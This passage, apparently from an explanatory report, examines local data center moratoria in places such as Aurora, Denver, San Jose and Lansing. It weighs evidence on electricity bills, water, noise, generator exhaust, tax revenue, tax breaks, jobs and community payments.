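In San Jose, reported applications grew from six in July to ten by December, while city staff were writing new standards. That fits the environmentalists' warning about a rush, although the two counts come from different sources and may cover different kinds of projects. Filing early gives less legal protection in California than in Colorado, so San Jose developers would depend partly on the city council to exempt pending applications.

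Denver's experience suggests that developers do not automatically rush to secure their projects before a pause begins. The city announced its plan on February 23, when Councilmember Paul Kashmann told The Denver Gazette (2026) that "there remains distance between the mayor's view and mine." The pause took effect 12 weeks later and blocked CoreSite's two remaining buildings, although the company had a strong reason to protect them. CoreSite may not have had complete plans ready, or may not have wanted another dispute while it finished the first building.

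### Acting before developers can file

Local governments can give developers less warning of a pause by adopting it first and holding the longer debate afterward. Larimer County, in northern Colorado, adopted a 30-day moratorium on January 27, 2026. On February 9 the board extended it to August 25, according to *Colorado Moratoria*, an online list of local measures. The county used the time to study water, power, noise and suitable locations. Developers couldn't file applications in the two weeks before the extension because the first moratorium already applied.

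California's 45-day emergency measures work similarly, though hastily written ones can fail in court, as Imperial County's did. A special voting threshold can also be an obstacle. Aurora's council blocked a new vote on the moratorium by 6–5 in October, when supporters needed seven votes, Voltgrid News reported. A high threshold makes it harder for a narrow majority to stop development suddenly, but each failed vote gives developers more warning.

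Another approach is to set the cutoff before the vote. New Hampshire and Massachusetts use the first public notice of a zoning change, so a developer there gains less by rushing to file after the announcement. Connecticut has no general rule like this for zoning applications, so a complete application filed between the notice and the vote can still be reviewed under the old rules. Global Common could have done this in Cromwell but apparently didn't have an application ready.

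Under the 180-day moratorium that Aurora, Illinois, adopted in September 2025, the city could still process filings at the applicant's own risk, and developers already preparing applications could appeal on grounds of hardship, according to the city's *Data Center and Warehouse Moratorium*. A hardship appeal lets a city treat a company that has spent a year on its plans differently from one that hurried to file after the announcement. The moratorium also covered warehouses, which made it harder for a developer to get approval for a large, plain building and later propose filling it with computers.

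## What is known about electricity bills, water, noise and exhaust

Residents of towns as far apart as Bow and Cromwell object to data centers for much the same reasons, mainly electricity costs, water, noise and pollution. Towns have some control over water, noise and exhaust because they can regulate cooling, sound levels and the distance between generators and homes. They have little control over electricity prices because utilities and power markets spread costs across whole regions. A town that refuses a data center can still pay more for electricity because of one in another state.

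### How one customer changes other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers both power and the network that delivers it. Power costs more as demand rises because grid operators run the cheapest plants first, then more expensive ones. In a wholesale market, the last plant they need usually sets the price paid to all of them. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay power plants in advance to be available on the days of highest demand. A large new customer raises prices in those auctions too, unless developers build enough new plants to keep up.

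Higher demand can lower each customer's network costs. Poles, wires and substations cost about the same however much electricity they carry, so when a data center pays a share of those costs, everyone else's share falls. That benefit can disappear if the utility has to build a new line for the data center and other customers pay for it.

Suppose a utility with 500,000 households builds a $200 million line for a 100 MW data center. Each year it charges its customers a tenth of that, or $20 million, for interest, profit, taxes and upkeep. The data center uses 80 MW on average and pays an ordinary delivery charge of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $10.5 million a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that households pay all the network costs that the data center doesn't.

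| Arrangement | Change in each household's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Households pay for the line, and the data center pays only its delivery charge | $19 more |
| The data center pays for the line as well as its delivery charge | $21 less |
| The utility builds the line, but the data center never opens | $40 more |

Paying for the line would nearly triple the data center's delivery cost, to about 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company might still accept that, since the building would probably cost around $1 billion before any computers went into it.

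### Bills through 2024

Research on the years before 2025 mostly doesn't support the complaint that data centers raised household bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that the average household's rate in 2024 was about 6 percent lower than it would have been without the data centers added since 2019.

Comparing states couldn't establish how data centers affect electricity rates, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore looked for something that influenced where data centers were built but had no connection to recent electricity prices. They used the length of the interstate highways that federal planners had proposed for each state in 1947. After adjusting for population and economic output, they found that each 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered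 residential rates by about 0.4 percent.

The method assumes that the highway plan is linked to prices only through data center growth. This may not hold, because states with more miles of planned highway may also have more cheap land for wind and solar farms. The plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data center growth, although Watten and Blanford used a statistical test designed for that problem. Both work for EPRI, which Latitude Media describes as a utility-owned research group, and utilities earn money by serving data centers.

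New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University, found that data centers had little effect on household electricity bills. It covers 2,277 data centers and bills in 24 states from 2014 through 2024. Bills averaged about $164 a month and were $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data center. When Garimella compared those ZIP codes only with places that had similar bills before the data center opened, the difference fell to 90 cents, which could easily be due to chance.

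Utilities usually charge the same rates across their territory, so a comparison of ZIP codes could miss an increase that everyone shares. Garimella also compared utilities and found that bills were 35 cents higher or $2 lower where data centers had opened, depending on how he weighted the utilities. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Causes other than data centers explain much of the increase in electricity bills that households had noticed. In October 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research center, pointed to the replacement of aging lines and damage from extreme weather, according to Latitude Media. They also found that states where demand grew tended to have lower rates, and an update with newer data led to the same conclusion. LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the price data through 2025.

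Garimella summed up his answer as "Mostly Not. Yet." His study and the one by Watten and colleagues both stop at 2024, before most of the large AI data centers opened. A utility can also take years to build a power line and add its cost to bills.

### Shortages since 2025

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the grid and power market that serves all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. It covers Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers, but not New England, Colorado or California.

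PJM's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that the capacity auction for 2028–29, which cost $16.4 billion, would have cost $6.3 billion less without data centers. The estimated difference over the last four auctions is $29.4 billion. In the first half of 2026, the added capacity costs accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 total cost of each megawatt-hour of wholesale power. That is about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $10 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours, if suppliers pass it on in full.

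The estimate counts only capacity costs, not any effect that data centers had on energy prices or transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). Energy prices rose by more than capacity prices did in the first half of the year, partly because January was unusually expensive. The monitor didn't estimate the data centers' share of that increase.

Customers are also paying for data centers that don't exist yet. In PJM's December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost, including $6.2 billion from ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If some of those are never built, customers will have paid to keep power plants available for them. PJM's market monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction so that they bear this cost.

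In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen in Texas if developers finished all 371 projects they had announced, totaling 38,900 MW, by 2030. In the main case, household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May through October, or about $15 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather they used.

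About 68 percent of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and 32 percent from new transmission, so making data centers pay for their own lines would leave most of the increase in place. Building gas plants next to the data centers reduced the increase more, to 0.92 cents, but it would also put more exhaust near their neighbors.

Developers may never build many of the announced projects. Even with only a quarter of the demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, down from 1.12 cents.

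Whether the grid could meet the added demand depended heavily on location. Without new infrastructure, adding 5,000 MW of demand at Houston left 34.5 gigawatt-hours unmet over the season, while adding the same amount at Childress, in rural northwest Texas, left more than 500 times as much unmet. This helps explain the appeal of old power plant sites such as the one in Bow.

These results are compatible with the falling rates before 2025. Watten and colleagues argue that new demand lowers average prices when the extra supply costs less than the existing system's average. Through 2024, the grid had spare capacity and new plants were fairly cheap. Since then, developers have faced long waits for gas turbines and transformers, and Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result.

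Data centers have clearly raised capacity costs in PJM, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused most of the increases in household bills before 2025. Their effect elsewhere depends on how quickly new supply arrives and who pays for it. In New England, where demand peaks at roughly 25,000 MW, the 900 MW campus proposed in Sutton would add nearly 4 percent to peak demand, and the 350 MW proposed in Bow would add about 1.4 percent. Both would raise regional prices if supply stayed the same. If either town rejected its project, that would do little to limit the increase if the developer moved elsewhere in New England.

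Any increase in electricity bills would burden lower-income households more, because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) described a study in which lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

### The industry's case for lower bills

Utilities and developers argue that data centers will save other customers money by sharing fixed costs. PG&E has estimated that every 1,000 MW of new data center demand could lower its customers' monthly bills by 1 to 2 percent, according to a memo on the website of the developer CloudHQ. By that estimate, the nearly 2,000 MW that data centers had requested around San Jose could lower bills by 2 to 4 percent.

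The estimate fits what Watten and colleagues found for earlier years, but it comes from a company that earns a return on the equipment it builds. The savings also depend on data centers using the power they request. If demand for AI fell and some data centers closed, the remaining customers would have to cover the fixed costs.

Even if data centers lower the average cost of electricity, customers may not get the savings. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, writes that some utilities ask regulators for rates based on new costs but old, lower sales. For example, a utility with costs of $1.05 billion and sales of 11 billion kilowatt-hours would need to charge about 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it used an earlier sales figure of 10 billion, it would charge 10.5 cents and keep the difference until the next rate case. The article is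 an opinion piece and Burgess works for a consulting firm, but regulators can check for the mismatch by requiring a sales forecast for the same year as the costs.

### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very large electricity customers and is meant to make them pay the costs they cause. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* counts 51 approved and 26 proposed tariffs and service rules of this kind in 36 states.

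The terms mostly protect against a data center that arrives late, uses less power than it promised or leaves early. Minimum contract lengths and minimum monthly charges are now common, according to the American Public Power Association's account of a review of 55 tariffs and similar rules. Martucci (2026) reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that utilities also increasingly ask for money up front and a fee for leaving early.

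Pennsylvania regulators' proposed model includes a minimum charge. A customer would sign a contract of at least five years and pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand, according to *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). A data center that reserved 100 MW but used only 40 MW would still pay demand charges on 80 MW. In Missouri, the utility Ameren requires contracts of at least 12 years from customers of 75 MW or more, and charges them for leaving early or reducing their contract by more than 20 percent, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026).

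Smaller projects can fall outside these rules. About 14 percent of the tariffs apply only to projects of 100 MW or more, so they would not cover the 99 MW data centers that developers favor in California. More than half have thresholds above 20 MW, the size of the project that led to Holyoke's ban.

Even a strict tariff can't easily account for higher wholesale prices, because every customer in the market pays them. It is also hard to say who should pay for a power line that serves a data center but also makes power more reliable for everyone nearby. University of Florida economist Kury (2026) warns in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* that the full effects on prices may take years to appear. According to Penn State, assigning more costs to data centers might not lower bills right away but could limit later increases.

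Seven large technology companies promised in March 2026 to pay for the energy infrastructure their data centers need. Latitude Media points out that this White House pledge contains no means of enforcement. The electricity tariffs that state regulators approve are binding, so they matter more to customers.

#### Colorado, California and New England

In Colorado, the Public Utilities Commission must approve rate changes by Xcel, the main utility in Denver and Aurora. Xcel expects data centers and other large customers to make up two-thirds of its new demand, according to Capital & Main's *As States Spend Millions to Woo Data Centers*. The company has asked for a large-load tariff (LLT), and in October campaigners circulated an *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026) to help residents take part in the case. The case gives Aurora residents a chance to influence their bills, which their city council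 can't offer.

California's interim rule for PG&E, from July 2025, generally makes very large customers pay for their connections up front. The state's commission left some questions for a later decision, including how much to refund those large customers. Other customers would end up covering the refunds. A 2025 state law also provides for the commission to assess whether data centers shift costs to other customers.

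In New England, state regulators set delivery rates, but the price of power is set mostly in a six-state market. Customers in all six states also share the cost of major transmission lines that the region needs for reliability. A state can make a data center pay for its own substation, but has no simple way to charge the data center for raising the regional price. New Hampshire's commission can approve a special contract for a single large customer, such as one in Bow, instead of writing a general tariff.

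### Comparisons with homes

Campaigners and developers both describe a data center's power use as the number of homes that would use the same amount. That number depends on how much electricity each home is assumed to use. *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, assumes that a Colorado household uses 8,302 kilowatt-hours a year. At that rate, one megawatt of continuous use equals about 1,055 homes, compared with about 800 at the national average. Capital & Main compared 18 MW with up to 12,000 homes, or up to 667 per megawatt.

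The share of its capacity that a data center uses can matter more. The Federation of American Scientists assumed that data centers always run at full capacity, but acknowledged that they may not. On that assumption, five very large projects in Colorado could use as much electricity as 84 percent of the state's households. Watten and colleagues assumed that data centers use half their capacity. Applying that assumption to the Colorado projects would halve the figure to 42 percent. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the new projects in Texas would use between 85 and 98 percent of their capacity.

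Developers' power figures can also leave out cooling and other equipment. If that equipment added 20 percent to Global Common's 300 MW figure for Cromwell, the site would need 360 MW.

### Water

Evaporating water is an effective way to cool a building because each gallon carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. The Federation of American Scientists puts average data center water use at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 11,400 gallons a day for each megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW data center running at full power would use about 417 million gallons a year.

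That is as much water as about 6,500 Colorado homes use, while the same data center would use as much electricity as 105,000 of them. The comparison understates the water loss, because much of the water people use indoors goes back through a treatment plant to a river, where others can use it again, while water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost to the local supply.

The figures for CoreSite's new 18 MW building in Denver are close to this average. Capital & Main reported that the building could use 230,000 gallons of water on its busiest day, or about 12,800 gallons per megawatt. CoreSite expects actual use to be lower and says the local utility has enough water. The peak still matters because it will probably come on a hot day, when residents also use the most water.

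Closed-loop cooling can reduce a data center's water use almost to zero once the system is full. Two data centers in Colorado Springs are intended to use no water, including Project Taurus, which city staff approved in June. Microsoft said in 2024 that its new designs would cool chips without evaporating water but would use slightly more electricity.

A closed-loop system needs more power because it moves heat into the air without evaporation. Fans can do this in cool weather. On a hot day, the air may be too warm to cool the liquid enough, so the operator runs chillers, which work like large air conditioners. The extra power needed depends on the climate and on how warm the chips can safely run.

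Generating the electricity can use water too. A gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, and a coal plant nearly 700, while wind and solar farms use almost none. The table compares two 100 MW data centers that get all their electricity from gas, assuming closed-loop cooling adds 10 percent to total power use.

| Yearly use at full power | Evaporative cooling | Closed-loop cooling |
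|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 876,000 MWh | 964,000 MWh |
| Water at the data center | 417 million gallons | Almost none |
| Water at the gas plants | 175 million gallons | 193 million gallons |
| Total water | 592 million gallons | About 193 million gallons |

Closed-loop cooling saves water overall in this example, even though the power plants use slightly more. Coal plants would use more than 600 million gallons with either type of cooling, so the choice of power supply would matter as much as the choice of cooling. A city can easily overlook the water that power plants use because it may come from a different river basin.

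A data center labeled "closed-loop" can still use a lot of water, because in some designs the liquid that recirculates past the chips passes its heat to an evaporative tower outside. A town that wants to save water should therefore limit gallons per day or ban evaporative cooling, as Aurora has done for future data centers. Using recycled water, which San Jose's proposed standards would accept as an alternative, protects the drinking supply, but the recycled water still evaporates.

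A data center that uses evaporative cooling can be one of a town's largest water users, as residents say. Whether it will cause a shortage depends on the local supply, and Pittsburg officials could truthfully say that a golf course may use more. People can't assess the risk of a shortage or the golf course comparison without measurements. The Federation of American Scientists wants data centers of 10 MW or more to report the water they use and discharge, a requirement it says Nebraska adopted in April.

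### Noise

Most of the constant noise comes from cooling fans and chillers, with a lower hum from transformers. Backup generators are much louder but usually run only for tests and power failures. Closed-loop cooling can make the constant noise worse because it needs more fans, so a council that bans evaporative cooling should also check its noise rules.

An increase of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the sound energy and sounds roughly twice as loud. Doubling the number of identical fans adds only 3 dB, a noticeable but not dramatic change. But a campus that grows from one building to eight could add 9 dB at a point equally far from all of them, even if each building seemed quiet enough when the city approved it.

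Noise also falls gradually with distance. Over open ground, the level from a small source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Moving a fan from 100 feet away to 750 feet, the setback Aurora's council was due to consider, would reduce the noise by about 17 dB. Noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly at first, so neighbors of a large building might get a smaller reduction.

Ordinary noise limits can miss a low hum. Most limits use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. C-weighted decibels, or dB(C), count low sounds almost fully.

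For example, a steady hum of 75 dB at 63 hertz, close to the lowest notes on a bass guitar, would read 49 on a meter set to dB(A), because that setting subtracts about 26 dB at that pitch. Colorado's nighttime limit in residential areas is 50 dB(A), so the hum would be legal. A meter set to dB(C) would read about 74, well above the limit of 65 dB(C) that Weld County, north of Denver, has adopted at the property line. The Federation of American Scientists says it isn't clear whether 65 is the right limit.

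Low sounds also pass through walls and windows more easily than high ones, and barriers block them less well. A resident may therefore hear the hum clearly in a quiet bedroom after an inspector has found no violation outside. Not every data center produces such a hum, and large, slow fans, sound-absorbing enclosures and careful placement can all reduce it.

A-weighted limits are known to understate low-frequency noise, because the scale gives low pitches less weight. The health effects of this noise are less certain, especially for infrasound, which is too low for most people to hear. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a two-year state investigation of low-frequency noise near homes, schools and farms, with special microphones and interviews with residents. In the meantime, towns can ask a developer for a sound study that reports each range of pitch separately, or measure the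 background noise before construction begins.

### Exhaust from backup generators

Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and fine soot, which can get deep into the lungs. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies diesel exhaust as carcinogenic to humans. How much a data center pollutes the local air depends mainly on how long its generators run and how clean they are.

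Backup generators usually run very little. CoreSite's building in Denver has 14, and the state permit lets each one run up to 25 hours a year outside emergencies. The permit also lets only two run at once, though that limit presumably applies to tests, since two generators couldn't power the whole building. CoreSite told Capital & Main that it expected less than 50 hours of use a year, and that generators at its other Denver data centers averaged as few as 10 hours.

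Federal standards divide diesel engines into tiers. Most data center generators are Tier 2, according to a report by the nonprofit Better Data Center Project, as described by Capital & Main. Tier 4 engines are much cleaner. The table applies the federal limits to a 3 MW generator, the size planned in Pittsburg, running at full power for 25 hours.

| Maximum emissions in 25 hours | Tier 2 | Tier 4 |
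|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | About 1,060 pounds, including some unburned fuel | About 110 pounds |
| Soot and other particles | About 33 pounds | About 5 pounds |

Actual tests often use less than full power and so produce less exhaust. But the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from a Tier 4 engine works only once it is hot, so it removes less of them in a test of a few minutes. The Bay Area's air agency already expects new backup engines of this size to meet Tier 4 levels. In Denver, neighbors asked CoreSite for cleaner generators, but the state approved a permit without them.

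A larger gap in the permits is that they generally don't limit how long generators can run during a power failure, because the engines are there to keep the computers going. If CoreSite's building lost power for a day, each engine it needed could run for 24 hours, nearly the whole yearly allowance for tests, and many would run at once. The worst exposure to exhaust is therefore rare, but it could be intense for people nearby.

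CoreSite's generators stand yards from a new senior living center and across the street from affordable housing, a park and a health clinic. People in the neighborhood already breathe more toxic air pollution than those in 93 percent of Colorado's census tracts. Alfonso Espino, an organizer there who has asthma, fears that exhaust during power failures will send more people to the hospital. CoreSite replied that it placed the generators toward the center of the site to reduce neighbors' exposure.

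Espino's fear is reasonable, but it would be hard to prove that one data center affected hospital visits when there are so many other sources of pollution nearby. Capital & Main cites research that air pollution associated with data centers nationwide could contribute to about 600,000 asthma cases a year and more than $20 billion in health costs by 2028. Those totals include pollution from the power plants that supply the data centers, so they don't measure the harm backup generators do to the people next door.

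The Federation of American Scientists proposes that operators pay for continuous air monitors at data centers of 10 MW or more within three miles of homes, schools or farms. Readings from before a data center opens would be especially useful, because residents could then compare pollution during a generator test with the usual levels from highways and factories.

Efforts to control electricity costs could make generators run more often. Pennsylvania's model tariff would reward large customers for reducing their demand on the grid and for generating power on site. A data center could reduce its demand by using batteries or postponing some computing, but it might also switch to its own generators when power is scarce. Its air permit would determine whether it could use diesel. CoreSite's permit allows its generators to run only during power failures, maintenance and tests. A city that wants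 to keep such a limit could make it a condition of its own approval.

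## Tax revenue, jobs and payments to neighbors

The main local argument for accepting a data center is the tax revenue it brings, which can pay for schools and services across a whole town, while its noise and exhaust mostly affect the people who live nearby. Supporters also point to construction work and permanent jobs, and note that a data center adds few new residents who would need schools and roads.

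### Taxes on buildings and equipment

Data center owners usually pay property tax every year on the land and buildings. Many places also tax the equipment, either yearly as property or through a sales tax at purchase. A use tax covers purchases on which the seller collected no local sales tax.

A data center's equipment can bring in more tax revenue than its building because owners keep replacing it. Electrical systems and structures can last more than 20 years, but AI work wears out some computing equipment in about three, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). Hong cites a Tax Foundation estimate that spending on machinery and equipment at a $5 billion data center could easily exceed $1 billion a year. At the 3.75 percent rate in the City of Aurora's *Use Tax*, the Colorado city would collect $37.5 million a year on $1 billion in annual purchases.

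Meta's data center in DeKalb, Illinois, brought local governments about $72 million in its first four years, the city manager said in IPM Newsroom's *DeKalb and Aurora are flush with data center cash*. Schools received about 60 percent ($43 million) and the city received 7 to 8 percent (roughly $5 million). A city council often decides whether to allow a data center, but its city can end up with only a small share of the tax revenue.

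Lynn McKee of Georgia State University said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* that property tax from data centers can equal about a third of a rural county's budget. McKee argues that people should consider what else could go on the land, since offices and shopping centers seldom come to these areas. The argument is weaker near a city, where a site has more possible uses.

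Housing costs a town more to serve than a data center does. At four homes an acre, for example, 140 acres would hold 560 homes. With one schoolchild for every two homes, the school district would gain 280 pupils. A data center on the same land might employ about a hundred people, many of whom would already live in the area or commute from another town.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. The Gazette reported that the developer QTS expects its campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to create more than 1,200 construction jobs and at least 105 permanent ones if it completes all seven phases.

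Industry totals often combine construction and permanent jobs. Straight Arrow News' *The big reason small cities want data centers* found no separate count of permanent jobs in a national industry report. The Colorado Municipal League's *Research Corner* cites another industry report that attributes 18,250 jobs in Colorado in 2023 to data centers. That is about 280 jobs for each of the 65 data centers the league counts, so the total probably includes construction workers and employees of suppliers.

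The Brookings Institution, a policy research organization, estimated in 2026 that a typical county's first large data center adds roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Counties that attract data centers were already growing faster than others, and studies that ignore this overstate the effect on jobs by a factor of three. Employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over ten years, but from a small base in most counties, and wages didn't change.

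Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng found larger gains when they tracked counties before and after their first data center opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment was about 0.9 percent higher after three years and 3.5 percent higher in the longer term, according to Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. In a county with 50,000 jobs, that would mean about 450 more jobs after three years and 1,750 more in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by about 5 percent.

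The two studies are hard to reconcile. They may differ in how fully they accounted for growth already under way. Yue and Zeng also found that gains varied widely by place, with rural areas gaining less than better-off cities and towns. Their study found that electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened, but Watten and colleagues found that data centers lowered household rates through 2024.

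A third study, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (2026), also found gains in employment and wages. It used counties' historical links to the fiber-optic network and the growth of large data centers abroad to predict where data centers would be built, so that local booms wouldn't distort the result. The effect on construction work was stronger in the short term, while the gains in total employment lasted.

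Local residents may not get all the construction jobs. Discussing rural communities, Brookings noted that new jobs are hard to distinguish from existing workers moving within the construction and computing industries. A specialized crew may leave for the next data center when the building is finished.

### What tax breaks cost

Local governments often give up part of the revenue to attract a data center. In July 2026, the city council of Trenton, Ohio, approved a 15-year tax break for Prologis, the company that also wants to build in San Jose. Prologis plans a 250 MW data center with four buildings on 140 acres. The city exempted 75 percent of the buildings' value from property tax, and WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) gives the expected results:

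| | During the tax break | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable value of the buildings | About $58 million | $233 million |
| Yearly tax for the school district | $824,000 | $3 million |
| Yearly tax for the city | $513,000 | $1.87 million |

The school district and city would give up about $3.5 million a year in tax revenue, or about $53 million over 15 years. That is about $440,000 for each of the 120 permanent jobs Prologis expects to create. Prologis is also paying about $1 million up front to the district and a career-technical school, which is less than a third of one year's tax break.

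A resident asked why Trenton would give a tax break to a project whose main appeal was its tax revenue. Mayor Ryan Perry replied that the business wouldn't come without one. If Perry is right, the city would have received nothing instead of $1.3 million a year had it refused. But a city can seldom check such a claim, because the company has an incentive to make it even if it isn't true.

Even the full tax in Trenton would be modest for such a large project. The city's finance director valued the buildings at $265 per square foot, or less than $1 million per megawatt. Data centers often cost about ten times that to build. Much of the cost is electrical and cooling equipment, and Ohio doesn't tax most business equipment as property.

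Other tax breaks are larger. QTS is to receive $529 million in tax rebates in Cedar Rapids, according to *Cedar Rapids City Council approves data center agreement* (Baranowski, 2025). The city is returning 70 percent of the property tax for 20 years. If that accounts for the whole rebate, local governments would keep about $227 million. In Parker, Colorado, Douglas County approved a rebate worth about $19 million over 35 years for a data center expected to create 16 jobs, according to KOAA's *DougCo commissioners approve Business Personal Property Tax rebate for Parker data center*, which works out to nearly $1.2 million per job.

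State exemptions can reduce local revenue too. Georgia waives both state and local sales taxes on computers and some construction materials for larger data centers. *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* (Tagami, 2026) put the value of Georgia's exemptions at $474 million in one fiscal year. At least 14 other states don't disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that Hong cites.

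In June 2026, the governors of Illinois and Ohio ordered pauses in their states' data center tax breaks, Fortune (2026) reported. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said data centers were asking for "too much for too little in return." *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, quotes an official who considered incentives necessary to attract data centers but warned that a place that gives away too much loses its main reason for wanting them.

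### Aurora's $24 million

During the August debate over a pause in Aurora, Colorado, City Manager Jason Batchelor said that data centers had generated more than $24 million in revenue. Sentinel Colorado's account of the meeting does not say over what period, so the annual amount is unclear.

The City of Aurora reported $467.1 million in general fund revenue and other sources for the first 11 months of 2023, or about $510 million for a full year at the same rate. The budget has probably grown since, so the percentages below may be slightly high.

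| If the $24 million came in over | Average per year | Share of the 2023 general fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24 million | 4.7 percent |
| 5 years | $4.8 million | 0.9 percent |
| 25 years | $1 million | 0.2 percent |

The $24 million more likely covers several years than one. To owe the city that much use tax in a single year, data centers would have had to buy $640 million of taxable equipment and supplies. Property tax could hardly account for the rest. QTS, which owns the city's largest data center, with a capacity of 160 MW, paid $4.55 million in property taxes on its Aurora site in 2026, according to Sentinel Colorado. The city shares that money with schools and other local bodies.

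Even $4.8 million a year would matter to a city with a tight budget. In March 2025, The Denver Gazette reported that Aurora expected to be $11.5 million short in 2026, partly because sales tax revenue had flattened.

The $24 million is still far below what industry figures might lead a council to expect. The report that the Colorado Municipal League cites credits data centers with $1.36 billion in state and local taxes in 2023, an average of about $21 million for each one in the state. That one-year average is nearly as much as Batchelor's total for all nine data centers in Aurora. However, the industry figure includes state taxes and may also count taxes paid by suppliers and workers.

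#### The proposed ban on incentives

Aurora has given up some of its revenue from data centers by approving a rebate of 40 to 60 percent of QTS's sales and use taxes, capped at about $19 million. With a 50 percent rebate, QTS would reach the cap after buying about $1 billion of taxable goods. The city would have kept about $19 million by then, and it would keep all the tax on later purchases.

On November 9, the council advanced a proposal to ban tax incentives for data centers, though it still needed at least one more vote. Councilmember Alison Coombs, who had supported a pause in August, pointed out that the council could already vote on "every sales and use tax incentive that comes before council," as Harford quoted her. A majority could therefore refuse a rebate without a ban.

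Coombs's objection is hard to answer if the ban is only meant to stop rebates the council dislikes. A later council could also repeal the ban by another vote. But with a ban, developers would know before choosing a site not to count on a rebate, and the council would not have to negotiate with a company that threatens to leave. The city could no longer offer a rebate in exchange for a larger setback or cleaner generators.

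Because of the moratorium, few new projects could ask for an incentive before October 2027. A ban on incentives would therefore first affect projects already under review, such as Microsoft's, if it covered them.

### Offers to residents

Developers have also begun to offer money and public facilities directly to the communities around their sites. In September 2026, the developers of a project in Frederick County, Maryland, were offering a package worth $110 million, including a $30 million elementary school and a water reclamation system. Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* describes it as the largest such offer in the country. The county has about 300,000 people, so the package comes to less than $400 per resident.

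Another developer promised $10,000 checks to 4,500 households, $45 million in all, if officials approved its 1,300-acre project. Many residents rejected the offer because of noise, falling property values and mistrust of the developer, and some worried it was a bribe (Tyson, 2026, *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households*).

The residents' complaint is easier to understand as an objection to making the checks depend on approval than as an accusation of bribery in the legal sense. Bribery in law usually means paying an official for a decision, and this developer made its offer to households in public. The condition gives people who might otherwise judge the project on its effects a reason to support it, and it gives their neighbors a reason to resent anyone who opposes it.

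The payment may also be too small for the people who live closest. A 2.5 percent drop in the value of a $400,000 house would cost its owner $10,000, as much as the check. Brookings found that home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent after a large data center arrived, but an average across a whole area is weak evidence about the houses next to the data center.

Both offers depended on approvals that the developers didn't yet have when the September reports appeared, so neither had changed a decision by then. In Trenton, Prologis raised its payroll pledge from $5 million to $9 million a year after residents and city leaders called the pay too low, and the council then approved the tax break. Residents still submitted a petition that same week to ban data centers larger than 25 MW.

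A community payment can also be small compared with the tax break that comes with it. QTS will pay up to $18 million over 20 years into a city-run fund in Cedar Rapids, or about 3 percent of its $529 million rebate.

### The union argument in Lansing

Construction unions often oppose pauses because much of the work comes before a data center opens. In Georgia, the head of a building trades council told Bloomberg Government that data centers support 25 million hours of work, enough to employ about 12,500 people full time for a year.

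The city council of Lansing, Michigan, heard a similar argument in the summer of 2026, before voting 7–1 for a 182-day moratorium. Jason Brown spoke for UA Local 333, a union of plumbers and pipefitters, whose work data centers need for their cooling systems. Brown said a moratorium suggested the city was "unwilling to hear any new ideas" about growth, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*. Brad Clark, a resident, accepted that the city needed time to write rules but warned that using the pause to exclude data centers would cost Lansing investment and tax revenue.

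Councilmember Ryan Kost, who drafted the moratorium, replied that it wasn't a signal for businesses to go elsewhere, since many other Michigan communities had adopted one too. By that comparison, Lansing is no more hostile to developers than those communities, but that doesn't help a pipefitter if the whole region pauses data center projects at once. Councilmember Trini Pehlivanoglu was more direct, saying the city couldn't promise to stay free of data centers and would use the six months to define them and write regulations.

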